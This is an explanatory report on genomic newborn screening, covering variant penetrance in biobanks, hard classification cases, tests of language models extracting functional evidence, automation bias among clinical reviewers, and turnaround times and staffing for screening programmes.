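Population studies examine the DNA of people who were not selected for having a disease, then check which carriers have it. Among about 500,000 UK Biobank participants, researchers found 115 with likely disease-causing variants in the two main osteogenesis imperfecta genes. Penetrance was 41% for *COL1A1* and 21% for *COL1A2*, but 73% for *COL1A1* variants that cut the protein short. The lower overall figures are therefore largely due to variants that swap one amino acid for another, and the researchers warn that ClinVar's labels for such variants may overstate the risk in screening.

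Tuberous sclerosis causes growths in the brain and other organs. Of 61 British and American adults with variants linked to it, 33 had no diagnosis or sign of it in their records, although the disease is thought to affect nearly everyone with such a variant and half of the participants were at least 55.

These studies can also underestimate penetrance. People with severe childhood disease may die young or be too ill to volunteer, and someone with no diagnosis in their records may still be ill. Gold, Zouk and colleagues (2026) examined how much the records miss in *Long-term Penetrance of Disease Variants in Genes Prioritized for Genomic Newborn Screening*. Their preprint, not yet peer-reviewed, covers 54 genes that experts favour for newborn screening. About one adult in 650 had a disease-causing variant or pair of variants in one of these genes.

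In a Boston hospital's biobank, 82 people had such variants. Diagnostic codes suggested disease in 32 (39%), but when researchers read the full medical records, they found a diagnosis or suggestive symptoms in 49 (60%). Fourteen of the undiagnosed participants had a clinical visit, which showed that three had more severe disease than their records indicated. One had the typical signs of hereditary fructose intolerance, including a lifelong dislike of sweet foods, which nobody had written down.

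The 60% figure probably overstates the risk in the general population, because people join a hospital biobank through medical care and symptoms such as muscle pain are common anyway. In UK Biobank, codes suggested disease in only 7.7% of the 665 people with variants in the 54 genes. Gold and colleagues could not read those participants' full records, so they added the 20.8-point gap from Boston to get 28.4%. If they had instead assumed that codes miss the same proportion of cases in both places, they would have got $7.7\%\times49/32$, or about 12%.

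The mix of variants also affects the average. In both biobanks, *RET* had the most carriers, most of whom had the same variant, known to have low penetrance. The count also includes people with one variant in an X-linked gene, many of whom could be women with mild symptoms or none. A reviewer should therefore not apply the average for 54 genes to a particular baby. British specialists have written separate advice for people who learn by chance that they have a *RET* variant. Their *Expert consensus on the reporting and clinical follow up of individuals* notes that cancer risk in this group is not well understood.

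Gold and colleagues conclude that many adults are ill without knowing why, and that the genes belong in newborn screening. Their data support the first point better than the second, since a disease that causes mild symptoms at 60 may not justify years of check-ups from birth. Low penetrance also does not rule a condition out of screening. *The History of and Advances in Newborn Screening* cites long QT syndrome, a heart rhythm disorder that can kill without warning. Experts recommend preventive treatment for people with a pathogenic variant even if their electrocardiogram is normal. One NewbornsInSA baby had a *KCNQ1* variant that usually causes a milder form, and an electrocardiogram confirmed that the heart was already affected.

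### Three cases that a score could not settle

The one affected child whom NewbornsInSA missed in testing had ethylmalonic encephalopathy, a severe metabolic disease. Both copies of the child's *ETHE1* gene had the same amino acid change. Classifying that change as likely pathogenic required biochemical results that the screening analyst did not have.

If the DNA evidence puts the probability that a child is affected at 60%, or odds of 1.5, a biochemical result six times more common in affected children than in others would raise it to 90%. A better pathogenicity score might help a little, but it would still be a prediction from the DNA. In *First-tier next-generation sequencing for newborn screening*, Stenton, Campagna and colleagues (2023) argue for biochemical tests as a second step after sequencing. NewbornsInSA is exploring metabolomics, which measures many small molecules in the blood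 at once, for the same purpose.

Another baby had two different variants in *BTD*, the gene for biotinidase deficiency. The disease is recessive, so it matters where the two variants are. If they are on different copies of the chromosome, the baby has no fully working copy of the gene. If they are on the same copy, the other gene works and the baby is a carrier. A pathogenicity score rates each variant separately, so it doesn't show which is the case.

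Short-read sequencing could not show whether the two variants were on the same chromosome, because they are more than 800 letters apart, too far for one fragment to cover both. Testing the parents usually answers this question, but the study does not collect their samples. The team knew that these two variants commonly occur together on one chromosome, so it assumed that the baby was a carrier and issued a low-chance result. The assumption is reasonable but unconfirmed, and a test of the enzyme's activity could check it.

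The team had little doubt about the *GCK* variant, which causes a mild form of diabetes with slightly raised blood sugar. They had to decide whether such a mild condition belonged in a screening report. An endocrinologist they consulted thought the result would spare the child unnecessary diabetes treatment. It could also matter to the mother, because if she has the variant too, doctors might otherwise treat her for gestational diabetes in a later pregnancy, which could do harm. The team reported a high-chance result. Another programme could reasonably have decided against it, because the decision depends on what the family gains from knowing rather than on how damaging the variant is.

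### Language models that read the papers

Reviewers spend much of their time finding and reading papers, so language models could help without deciding anything. Saadat and Fellay tested how well two OpenAI models, gpt-4o-mini and o4-mini, handle functional evidence. The second works through a problem in steps before it answers. Both are small, older models, and current ones may do better.

The researchers built their benchmark from ClinGen's files. Of 11,527 variants that ClinGen's experts had classified, 1,709 had functional evidence. The models first had to judge from each of 1,058 abstracts, half of them relevant, whether the paper reported an experiment on specific variants. They then received 466 full papers, each paired with a variant, and had to find the variant in the paper, extract the experiments, and decide whether the experiments showed damage and how strong the evidence was.

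| Task | gpt-4o-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant abstracts found (recall) | 90% | 88% |
| Irrelevant abstracts rejected (specificity) | 59% | 65% |
| Papers in which the model located the variant | 339 | 323 |
| Share of those papers with a clear answer on damage | 99% | 92% |
| Correct answers on damage | 93% | 96% |
| "No damage" findings recognised (specificity) | 37% | 83% |
| Correct strength of evidence | 36% | 34% |

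Either model could do the first screen of abstracts and would save some reading, but it would miss about one relevant paper in ten. A reviewer cannot see which papers the model dropped. For a rare variant with only one published experiment, missing that paper could change the classification.

The 96% for o4-mini is less impressive than it sounds, because about nine in ten of the papers it answered on do show damage, and a program that always answered "damage" would have been right about 90% of the time. The specificity is more informative, but it rests on few cases. The published percentages imply that gpt-4o-mini correctly identified 13 of 35 "no damage" papers and o4-mini 24 of 29. With only 29 cases, o4-mini's true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 92%.

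The accuracy figures also exclude every paper in which the model could not locate the variant or gave no clear answer. Across all 466 pairs, o4-mini gave the right answer for about 61%, a wrong one for about 2% and none for the rest. Saadat and Fellay designed the system to abstain when in doubt because attaching an experiment to the wrong variant is dangerous. This is sensible, but it leaves the reviewer to read more than a third of the papers unaided.

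Both models graded the strength of the evidence poorly, choosing the correct option out of four about a third of the time. Strength depends on details such as how many known variants the laboratory used as controls, and these details are often in a figure or a supplementary file. If a model grades supporting-level evidence as strong, the evidence odds rise from 2.08 to 18.7, and a variant with three points from other evidence moves from uncertain to likely pathogenic.

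A reviewer who uses such a summary still has to open the paper and confirm that the experiment concerns the same variant, which the paper may call by another name, and that the model reported the result correctly. The reviewer must then judge the controls and whether the experiment measured the function that fails in the screened disease. Grading the strength of the evidence has to remain the reviewer's job. The test did not measure whether reviewers work faster or make fewer mistakes with the summaries. OpenAI models also extracted the answer key from the experts' comments and scored the written summaries, so the benchmark partly depends on language models.

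Saadat and Fellay describe three projects from 2025 in which other teams tested related tasks. CGBench tests whether language models can extract and score evidence as ClinGen's experts do. The Evidence Aggregator collects published cases for analysts diagnosing rare diseases. AutoPM3 searches the text and tables of papers for patients who have the variant on one chromosome and a known pathogenic variant on the other, which is a kind of evidence used in recessive disease. This could help a reviewer classify a new *BTD* variant, but papers about other patients cannot show whether the two variants in the baby under review are on the same chromosome.

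## Whether reviewers notice when the software is wrong

Software can lead a reviewer into two kinds of mistake, both forms of automation bias. An error of commission is accepting a wrong output, such as a proposed "likely pathogenic" classification for a harmless variant. An error of omission is overlooking something because the software did not flag it. Hospitals can reduce automation bias but not reliably remove it, according to the 2021 paper *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*.

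Showing reviewers a proposed classification mostly leads to errors of commission. A reviewer who first reads "likely pathogenic" may look for evidence that fits and may interpret an ambiguous experiment as showing damage. Reading "likely benign" first can also lead to an error of omission, because the reviewer then has little reason to search the literature.

Omissions are probably the bigger risk with a ranked list, because a reviewer who finds a plausible variant near the top may stop there. The software may also leave variants off the list altogether. In *Balancing automation and expertise*, a 2026 UK study of genes that cause lupus, AI prioritisation left 2,906 variants for manual review, while an expert-guided approach left 8,391. Most of the other 5,485 were presumably harmless, but reviewers can't notice a mistake among variants they never see, as with the *C2* deletion that the AI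 ranking missed in South Australia.

A ranking also puts a variant at the top when none of the variants causes disease. *Exploring the strengths and limitations of AI-driven variant prioritization versus manual curation*, also from 2026, covers 22 patients with suspected inherited immune disorders who were still undiagnosed after earlier sequencing. The AI rankings were inconsistent, particularly for patients without a clear disease-causing variant. Most babies flagged in a screening programme also lack a clear disease-causing variant.

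### Experiments with genetics professionals

No published experiment seems to have given variant scientists deliberately wrong software output and counted how often they noticed. *AI-Enhanced Sensemaking* (2024) describes a prototype AI assistant for genome analysis that was developed with genetics professionals, but its effect on their work had not yet been tested.

Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent*, came closest to testing this. They asked 15 genetic analysts to classify variants from real patients and decide which of the 28 ACMG/AMP criteria applied. Each analyst assessed three variants without AI, three with the general chatbot DeepSeek, and three with ClinGeX, a specialised system the researchers built on a language model. An expert panel accepted 10 of the 45 conclusions analysts reached without AI, 7 of 45 with DeepSeek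 and 23 of 45 with ClinGeX.

The difference between 10 and 7 could easily be due to chance. But the published differences also imply that analysts graded the strength of evidence correctly about ten percentage points less often with DeepSeek than without AI, possibly because some of them adopted the chatbot's mistakes. With ClinGeX, the panel still rejected 22 of the 45 conclusions, and the comparison does not show whether the analysts in those cases had accepted a wrong answer from the software or overruled a right one.

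Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, did test wrong outputs on medical geneticists, although the task was to recognise syndromes in photographs of faces. For each syndrome, they chose two images their AI classified correctly and one it got wrong. The 31 geneticists diagnosed each of 18 images, then saw the AI's prediction and answered again. Thirteen also saw an explanation that highlighted the parts of the face that had influenced the prediction.

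Two studies from other fields also compared answers before and after AI advice. In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), the model was wrong in 264 of 800 assessments. In those 264, 28 answers changed from right to wrong and only 5 from wrong to right. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study, tested people who interpret X-rays, including students. The table gives the change in the share of correct answers, in percentage points:

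| Participants | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Geneticists, prediction only | +19.0 | −21.3 |
| Geneticists, prediction and explanation | +14.6 | −20.5 |
| Clinicians assessing the larynx | +14.7 | −8.7 |
| All X-ray readers | +13.4 | −4.8 |
| X-ray students | +13.0 | −9.6 |

All of these participants had formed their own view first, and wrong advice still made every group less accurate.

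Whether AI helps on average depends on how often it is wrong. If $e$ is its error rate, $g$ the gain when it is right and $l$ the loss when it is wrong, then

$$\text{average change}=(1-e)\,g-e\,l$$

For the geneticists who saw only predictions, $e$ was one third, so the average change was $\frac{2}{3}\times19.0-\frac{1}{3}\times21.3\approx5.6$ points, which is the overall gain that Sümer and colleagues report. With an error rate of 5%, the same formula gives a gain of 17 points. The geneticists' accuracy would still fall by about 21 points on cases where the AI was wrong, and perhaps by more, since people may check a tool less carefully if it is nearly always right. A programme that measured only average accuracy would not detect this fall.

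### Ranked lists and experience

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 patients without AI or with one of three outputs from GPT-4, now an old model: a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. When the AI's top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists with the ranked list gave the same wrong answer in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with 25% to 31% for radiologists with the other two formats.

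In three of the seven cases where the list's first diagnosis was wrong, the right one appeared further down. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. But GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format, and radiologists might have made some of them anyway. With only four to seven wrong diagnoses per format, the size of the difference is very uncertain.

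Experienced clinicians seem somewhat less likely to be misled by AI errors. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a 2025 study of ear infections, wrong AI diagnoses influenced medical students most and had no visible effect on doctors with at least 11 years of clinical work. In the larynx study, trainees also seemed to follow the model more often than chief physicians did, but the difference was not statistically significant.

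The best-known earlier experiment had more discouraging results. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes how Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly, respectively.

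That 2023 experiment showed that even specialists can follow bad advice, but its figures do not predict how often they will. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, found a rate of about 7% for automation bias in its purest form.

### How far the results apply to variant review

Variant reviewers have some protection that these participants lacked. They can consult databases and papers, and a multidisciplinary team discusses a variant before anyone reports it. Under the points system, a wrong pathogenicity score cannot make a variant reportable by itself. A proposed class or a literature summary is riskier because it combines several pieces of evidence, which makes an error in one of them harder to see.

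In other ways, variant review is probably harder. A radiologist who doubts a suggestion can look at the image again, while a reviewer may have to read papers for hours to show that a proposed class is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in an annotation task and corrected wrong ones less often when doing so took extra effort. If a laboratory's software accepts a proposed class with one click but requires a written justification to change it, reviewers will probably leave more errors uncorrected. A baby who seems healthy also has no symptoms that would alert the reviewer to a mistaken "likely benign" classification.

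The experiments also had far higher error rates than a laboratory would tolerate, with about a third of outputs wrong in the face and larynx studies. Reviewers in a working programme would see errors less often and might be less alert to them. The effect in variant review is probably in the same direction, but not of the same size.

### How often reviewers disagree with each other

Reviewers also make mistakes and disagree with each other when they work without software. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, analysts with three to eight years of experience who worked without AI satisfied the expert panel in only 22% of cases. The task was demanding and the panel could be wrong, but the result still suggests that a reviewer working alone may not find the right answer.

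Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, measured disagreement directly. Eight pathologists each assessed 658 cases with and without AI, with a four-week gap between the two rounds. Without AI, they were right in 83.2% of readings, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.55. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

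$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If two answers were equally common, two pathologists would agree half the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.55 would mean they agreed in 77.5% of cases.

With AI, accuracy rose to 91.7% and kappa rose to 0.76, which corresponds to 88% agreement in the same example. In this trial, pathologists agreed more because more of them were right. But agreement also rises when everyone follows the same wrong suggestion, so higher agreement is not proof for a laboratory that the software is working well.

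A fair test of software in variant review would compare reviewers who use it with reviewers who do not, on the same variants. A perfect reviewer is the wrong standard, since in the NewbornsInSA test the analyst missed an affected child and the script did not.

### Scores without reasons

If a model gives only a pathogenicity score for a variant, such as 0.9, a reviewer can look up the variant's frequency and read papers about it, but cannot tell whether the score is based on a sound feature or a misleading one. Maheshwari and colleagues worry that this lack of insight could also affect how professionals evaluate their own interpretations.

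Explaining every score could also use up the time that the software saves. The lupus study assumes that reviewing a variant takes five minutes, so removing 5,485 variants saves about 457 hours. Spread over the 2,906 variants that remain, the saving is

$$\frac{457\times60}{2906}\approx9.4\text{ minutes per variant}$$

If reviewers spent an extra nine or ten minutes on each remaining variant to work out why the software had selected it, they would save no time.

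One reply is that validated performance matters more than explanation. A laboratory that has calibrated a score knows how strongly a given range of scores indicates disease, even if nobody can explain an individual score. Maheshwari and colleagues quote Zaunseder and colleagues, who say that validation studies must prove that machine learning is reliable before screening programmes adopt it, but who do not ask for an explanation of each result.

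This is a good argument for using a score as one piece of evidence. But validation shows how often the software is wrong, not which results are wrong. To catch individual errors, a reviewer needs independent evidence such as an enzyme test, which would be more useful than an explanation of how the model reached its score.

*Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) reports that physicians are unlikely to adopt a language model's conclusions in high-risk situations without a transparent justification. It is less clear whether explanations make doctors more accurate. In the trial by Spitzer and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning raised radiologists' accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no AI, while a diagnosis without reasoning brought no clear improvement. But GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step. In an analysis limited to cases where all formats were right or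 all were wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect.

In the face study, geneticists who saw explanations were misled by wrong predictions about as often as those who did not, although their confidence fell further. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations did not undo the harm from biased AI recommendations.

References can mislead too. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports on 46 physicians who answered questions alone and then with a language model. When the model's advice came with a supporting citation, they adopted correct advice more often (77% versus 34%) but resisted wrong advice much less often (35% versus 92%). This is a particular danger with literature summaries, because a real paper about a different variant in the same gene can look like support.

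*Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews research suggesting that explanations reduce over-reliance when verifying the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a ClinVar entry for a variant in *LRP6* cited a family as evidence, but ClinGeX reported that the family had a different variant. A reviewer can confirm that by opening the paper about the family, whereas a list of the 92 features behind a CAPICE score offers nothing as easy to verify.

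### Safeguards

The simplest safeguard is to have reviewers classify the variant before they see the software's proposal. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that deciding first reduces over-reliance. But Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions brought little benefit once doctors had formed a hypothesis. These findings are compatible, since people who stick to their first view resist good advice as well as bad. However, a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, also summarised in *AI Consilium*, found that AI improved doctors' performance whether it gave the first or the second opinion.

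Reviewers who judge a case before seeing the software's proposal may still abandon a correct answer, as geneticists did in the face study. But judging first leaves a record of what the reviewer thought without the software, so a laboratory could require a colleague to check any case in which the reviewer changed the class after seeing the proposal. This would not work for a ranked list, because the software has already influenced what the reviewer sees.

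A second reader helps most if the two readers work independently. Suppose each reader accepts 20% of the software's wrong outputs. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would accept a wrong output $0.2\times0.2=4\%$ of the time. If both saw the same proposal and found it convincing for the same reasons, the figure could be close to 20%. The second reader should therefore see the evidence without the software's classification or the first reader's conclusion. Reading every flagged case twice would roughly double the work, so a programme might reserve second readings for new variants and for conditions without a confirmatory biochemical test.

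Planted test cases would directly measure whether reviewers notice errors. A laboratory could add stored samples with known answers to the normal workload, replace the software's proposal with a wrong one, and remove the cases before anyone reports them. It would also need to test omissions, for example by ranking a known harmful variant near the bottom of the list. Such tests are more informative about a laboratory than about one reviewer, because a reviewer who accepts one wrong output in ten would still have about a 12% chance ($0.9^{20}$) of catching all of 20 planted errors.

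In a survey of professionals by Berkstresser and colleagues, 64.3% of respondents had no formal training in AI and 89.3% said they would take a course. Respondents with training rated their own knowledge more highly, but this does not show that they would catch more errors. Maheshwari and colleagues recommend continuous training on the specific tools staff use. Under the AI Act, people who oversee high-risk systems are expected to keep automation bias in mind, but training on specific tools is probably more useful than a general warning about that bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accurate expectations of a system's performance as a possible remedy for automation bias. Reviewers could form these expectations by studying cases their own software got wrong.

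Laboratories can also log each time a reviewer overrides the software, but the override rate alone doesn't show how often reviewers catch its errors. They would override it in 5% of cases if it were wrong in 5% and they caught every error, or if it were wrong in 10% and they caught half. When 11 experienced professionals used ClinGeX for a month, they fully adopted its conclusion in 70 of 96 analyses, partly adopted it in 21 and rejected it in 5. Without independent answers, nobody can tell whether five rejections were too few. A log is more informative if it also records the reviewer's first judgement, the software's version and the result of any later confirmatory test.

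## Turnaround times and the time left for review

Second readings and literature searches take time, and the disease determines how much time a laboratory has. Some conditions on screening panels can disable or kill a baby in as little as five days, according to the Kansas Newborn Screening Program's *Newborn Blood Spot Collection* (2025). In its *Newborn Screening Timeliness Goals*, HRSA, the US agency that supports state screening programmes, defines a condition as time-critical if it can cause acute symptoms in the first days of life and needs immediate treatment. *Newborn screening timeliness quality improvement initiative* reports that specialists in metabolic disease classed 16 of the 35 disorders then on the recommended US panel as time-critical.

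Other diseases leave weeks, months or years before treatment starts. In most of the programmes covered by *Systematic Review of Newborn Screening Programmes for Spinal Muscular Atrophy*, babies with spinal muscular atrophy started treatment at a median age of 15 to 48 days. Familial haemophagocytic lymphohistiocytosis, an immune disorder, can kill within months. Rentia (2026), in *Screening babies' genomes could save lives. Here's how it would work*, describes a girl who received a bone marrow transplant at six months after BabyScreen+ found the disease. NewbornsInSA also screens for *APOB* variants that raise cholesterol. Statin treatment for these starts only at the age of eight, so a result at two months, which would be too late for a time-critical disease, would still be early enough.

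### Official targets for the heel prick

The US goals cover the time from birth until the laboratory informs the baby's healthcare provider of the result. California Department of Public Health's *NewSTEPs 360* gives the limits as five days for a positive result for a time-critical condition and seven days for every other result. The aim is to meet these limits for 95% of babies.

Laboratories have struggled to meet recommended times even with established tests. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, examined data from 38 states for 2012 to 2015 and found that most had not screened babies within the recommended times. Under a later improvement scheme, the share of time-critical results reported within five days of birth rose from 40% in 2016 to 58% in 2018, according to HRSA. In April 2025, the US health secretary terminated the committee that had set the goals, according to the American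 College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG, 2025).

Transport can take up much of the turnaround time. In *Results of the Hungarian Newborn Screening Pilot Program for Spinal Muscular Atrophy*, staff took blood a median of three days after birth. The sample cards, most sent by ordinary post, reached the laboratories at a median of 6.5 days, apparently also counted from birth. The laboratories then needed only 24 to 48 working hours.

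Dutch parents expect a letter with the results within 35 days of the heel prick, according to *Sex-specific newborn screening for X-linked adrenoleukodystrophy*. This limit is for informing parents and would be far too long a wait to treat an urgent disease. If the laboratory finds an abnormality, the family's general practitioner contacts the parents.

### Measured times in genomic programmes

Programmes that test DNA measure turnaround time from different starting points. *A Voluntary Statewide Newborn Screening Pilot for Spinal Muscular Atrophy* reports times for a DNA test that did not involve sequencing, run by Early Check, a research programme in North Carolina. *Newborn screening and genomics* (InSight+, 2025) gives the BabyScreen+ team's average turnaround time. *Rapid genome sequencing for critically ill infants*, a Turkish pilot with ten patients, concerns diagnosis rather than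 screening but helps to show how long urgent sequencing takes.

| Programme | Start of the clock | Time to result |
|---|---|---|
| Early Check, consent before birth | Birth | Median 13 days |
| Early Check, consent after birth | Birth | Median 21 days |
| BabyScreen+ | Not stated | Average 13 days |
| NewbornsInSA | Birth | Average 61 days |
| Turkish pilot (diagnosis) | Sample receipt | Average 169 hours, or 7 days |

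BabyScreen+ had a target turnaround of two weeks, according to *Genomic Screening Consortium for Australian Newborns (GenSCAN)*. Its 13-day turnaround would be good whichever of the likely starting points it was counted from, but still too long for a disease that can kill within five days.

Sequencing can be faster than these averages suggest. Kingsmore and colleagues state that rapid genome sequencing takes about as long as biochemical screening. They also asked specialists how treatment from day 5 of life could have helped 104 critically ill children whose diagnoses the group's prototype had found. The specialists thought treatment could have prevented symptoms completely in seven children, mostly in 21 and partly in 13. These are judgements about past cases, and they assume results several days sooner than BabyScreen+ delivers them.

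### What took 61 days in South Australia

NewbornsInSA aims to report within six to eight weeks and managed this for 41% of its first 100 cases. Families received results on day 61 of the baby's life on average, with a standard deviation of 15.9 days. Chowdhury and colleagues do not state when the clock for the target starts, but their figures fit a clock that starts at birth. If the times followed a normal distribution, with $\Phi$ as its cumulative form, the share of results delivered by day 56 would be

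$$\Phi\left(\frac{56-61}{15.9}\right)\approx0.38$$

which is close to the 41% that the study reports.

The team names four causes of delay. Some parents consented only after the birth, up to two weeks later. The laboratory collected samples into batches before sequencing them. Eighteen of the 100 samples fell short of the required coverage and needed top-up sequencing. Finally, complex variants had to go to the multidisciplinary team for discussion, which is the only one of the four causes that belongs to the review of variants.

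Chowdhury and colleagues do not divide the 61 days among the four causes. Separate averages for babies with and without flagged variants would roughly show how much time review added. But classifying a variant took between minutes and several hours, so this work can explain only a small part of the total. Waiting for a specialist's opinion or the next meeting may well take longer than the classification.

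Early Check gives a clearer measure of the delay from consent, because all its babies had the same test. Parents of 932 babies consented before the birth, and parents of the other 11,133 consented a median of 14 days after it. In both groups, the laboratory reported about five days after it could match a baby's stored sample to a consent form. Late consent therefore seems to account for the whole eight-day difference between the groups. Routine state screening, which did not have to wait for the study's consent, returned its results at a median of five days.

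Asking parents for consent during pregnancy is an obvious remedy, but it requires access to families before the birth. Early Check enrolled only 8% of its babies that way. NewbornsInSA now obtains most consent during pregnancy and sequences several times a week, and its staff need to discuss complex variants less as they gain experience. The team expects all three changes to shorten the turnaround time.

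How a laboratory organises its work seems to affect turnaround time more than the sequencing method does. *Multiplexable, High-Throughput DNA-Based Technologies in Screening and Confirmatory Testing of Newborn Conditions* reports that exome sequencing took 7 days from sample preparation to result in a study that used it to confirm earlier results, and 112 days in one that used it for screening. Sequencing selected genes took 5 to 15 days.

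### Whether short deadlines require AI

Soriano Longarón and colleagues start from the premise that "it is necessary to use artificial intelligence" to interpret so much data within a short turnaround time. There is better evidence that the volume of data makes AI necessary than that the turnaround time does.

The South Australian figures give little reason to expect AI to speed up results much. If software classified every variant instantly and saved a full working day per baby, the average turnaround would fall from 61 days to 60. The programme needed to save five days to bring its average within the target. Earlier consent could save up to two weeks for some families, and more frequent sequencing would save time for every family. AI would also do little to shorten the longest case discussions, because the specialists were often deciding whether to report a mild or late-onset disease.

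AI alone also could not have met the five-day US limit in the Turkish hospital, because extracting and sequencing the DNA took 100 hours on average. A baby whose blood was taken 24 hours after birth would be 124 hours old, four hours past the limit, before anyone had a list of variants to review.

But faster interpretation matters more as a laboratory removes the other delays. In Turkey, up to 69 of the 169 hours were spent outside the laboratory work, on tasks that included data analysis and a meeting of the whole team. Halving those 69 hours would shorten the total by about a fifth. A screening programme that sequenced daily and obtained consent before birth would be in a similar position, and would gain much more from faster interpretation than NewbornsInSA would have.

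The premise is mostly right that the volume of variants requires automation, since no country could have people read every rare variant in every newborn. It is less convincing about the need for AI, because the programmes in England, Belgium and South Australia already reduce the workload with fixed rules. Trained models could help most by sorting new amino acid changes. If a model safely removed most of the harmless ones, a programme could look for unfamiliar variants without having to review half its babies. It would then miss fewer affected children with the same staff, whether or not results came sooner.

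### How many reviewers a country would need

The Netherlands screened about 164,000 newborns in 2023, according to Smits and colleagues. Let $N$ be the number of newborns, $f$ the share whom the software flags, $t$ the review time per flagged baby in hours, and $H$ the hours that one full-time reviewer works in a year. The number of reviewers is then

$$R=\frac{N\times f\times t}{H}$$

In South Australia, the script flagged 47% of babies. With 30 minutes per baby and 1,600 working hours a year, a Dutch programme with the same filter would need

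$$\frac{164{,}000\times0.47\times0.5}{1{,}600}\approx24$$

full-time reviewers. With two hours per baby, it would need about 96. Both review times are assumptions, because Chowdhury and colleagues give only the range from minutes to several hours. The result depends even more on the filter:

| Share of babies flagged | Babies to review each year | Reviewers at 30 minutes each | Reviewers at two hours each |
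|---|---|---|---|
| 47% (NewbornsInSA) | 77,080 | 24 | 96 |
| 5% (upper estimate for the Generation Study) | 8,200 | 2.6 | 10 |
| 2.3% (BabyDetect) | 3,772 | 1.2 | 4.7 |

The first row is uncertain because it is based on 100 babies. The true share could plausibly be between 37% and 57%, which would require 19 to 29 reviewers at 30 minutes per review. A Dutch gene list would probably be shorter than the South Australian one, at least at first, which would reduce the number of reviewers needed. Second readings, multidisciplinary meetings, training and repeat reviews after a software update would increase it, but the calculation does not include them.

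An average also hides how unevenly the work is spread. Suppose nine in ten flagged babies take ten minutes each to review and the tenth takes four hours. The average would be 33 minutes, and the programme would need about 26 reviewers, who would spend 73% of their time on the difficult tenth. Software that halved the time for the difficult cases would save 36% of the work, compared with 14% if it halved the time for the easy ones. Developers who want to relieve reviewers should therefore test their tools on the cases that take hours.

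It is unclear whether a country could recruit such a team. Rentia reports that many US states have not yet fully introduced screening for every condition that federal guidelines recommend, partly because their laboratories are already stretched. Zornitza Stark, who co-leads BabyScreen+, told Rentia that the field had made no progress on expanding from a small pilot to national scale.

### Reviewing under time pressure

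A shortage of reviewers also affects accuracy if people respond by skipping steps. Chowdhury and colleagues report how long classification took, but not whether the quicker classifications were less accurate. Their study therefore cannot show how much time a reviewer needs to be reliable, and the likely effects of a deadline have to be inferred.

A hurried reviewer would probably skip the slowest steps first, such as searching for papers under a variant's older name or asking a specialist. In a screening programme, this would tend to cause missed cases, because an unfinished review can leave a variant classed as uncertain and the baby with a low-chance result that looks like any other. The *ETHE1* case in South Australia went wrong in this way, although the analyst there lacked biochemical results rather than time.

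When the software proposes a class, it could change the direction of reviewers' errors. Accepting the proposal is then the quickest way to finish, even if it is wrong, so time pressure would probably increase automation bias.

Pressure also builds up well before the workload exceeds the available hours. In a standard queueing model with one reviewer, randomly arriving cases and review times that vary widely, the average wait before a review starts is

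$$W=\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,t$$

where $\rho$ is the share of working time that the reviewer is busy and $t$ is the average review time. At two hours per case, a reviewer who is busy 80% of the time keeps a case waiting for eight working hours on average. At 95%, the wait is 38 hours, or about a working week. A large shared team would have shorter queues than this, but it would still need some spare capacity. The 24 or 96 Dutch reviewers are therefore a minimum.

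Batching makes the queue worse. If a sequencing run covered 24 babies and the software flagged 47% of them, the reviewer would receive about 11 cases at once. At two hours each, the reviewer would finish the last case nearly three working days after starting the first. Filling the sequencing machine can save a laboratory money, but hurried or late reviews can offset some of that saving.

### Ways to protect review time

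A laboratory can review flagged variants for time-critical conditions first. This needs little extra staff time, but the other families wait longer. It also doesn't shorten the time a sample waits in a batch, because the laboratory can't tell which babies are urgent until it has sequenced their samples. To identify those babies within days, the laboratory would have to sequence every sample quickly, in smaller and more expensive runs.

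Parallel biochemical tests remove much of this pressure. If the heel-prick tests cover the urgent metabolic diseases, the genomic result can take weeks without endangering babies who have those diseases. In NewbornsInSA, the metabolic team was already caring for the baby with MCAD deficiency when the genomic report arrived. The Dutch professionals whom Smits and colleagues interviewed expected sequencing to enter screening gradually, combined with biochemical tests, though they felt this would limit what it could offer. Wendy Chung, who leads GUARDIAN, told Rentia that sequencing should not replace the current tests.

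The programme then has to pay for two systems, and babies with urgent diseases that have no biochemical marker remain unprotected. The tests also save time only if they run side by side. In the Dutch pilot for adrenoleukodystrophy, an inherited disease that can damage the brain and adrenal glands, samples that needed two tests took 7 days on average, those that needed three took 12, and those that needed all four took 21. Biochemical confirmation can take even longer. One baby in BabyDetect with a disorder of fat metabolism did not start standard treatment until five months of age because the biochemical results took months to arrive.

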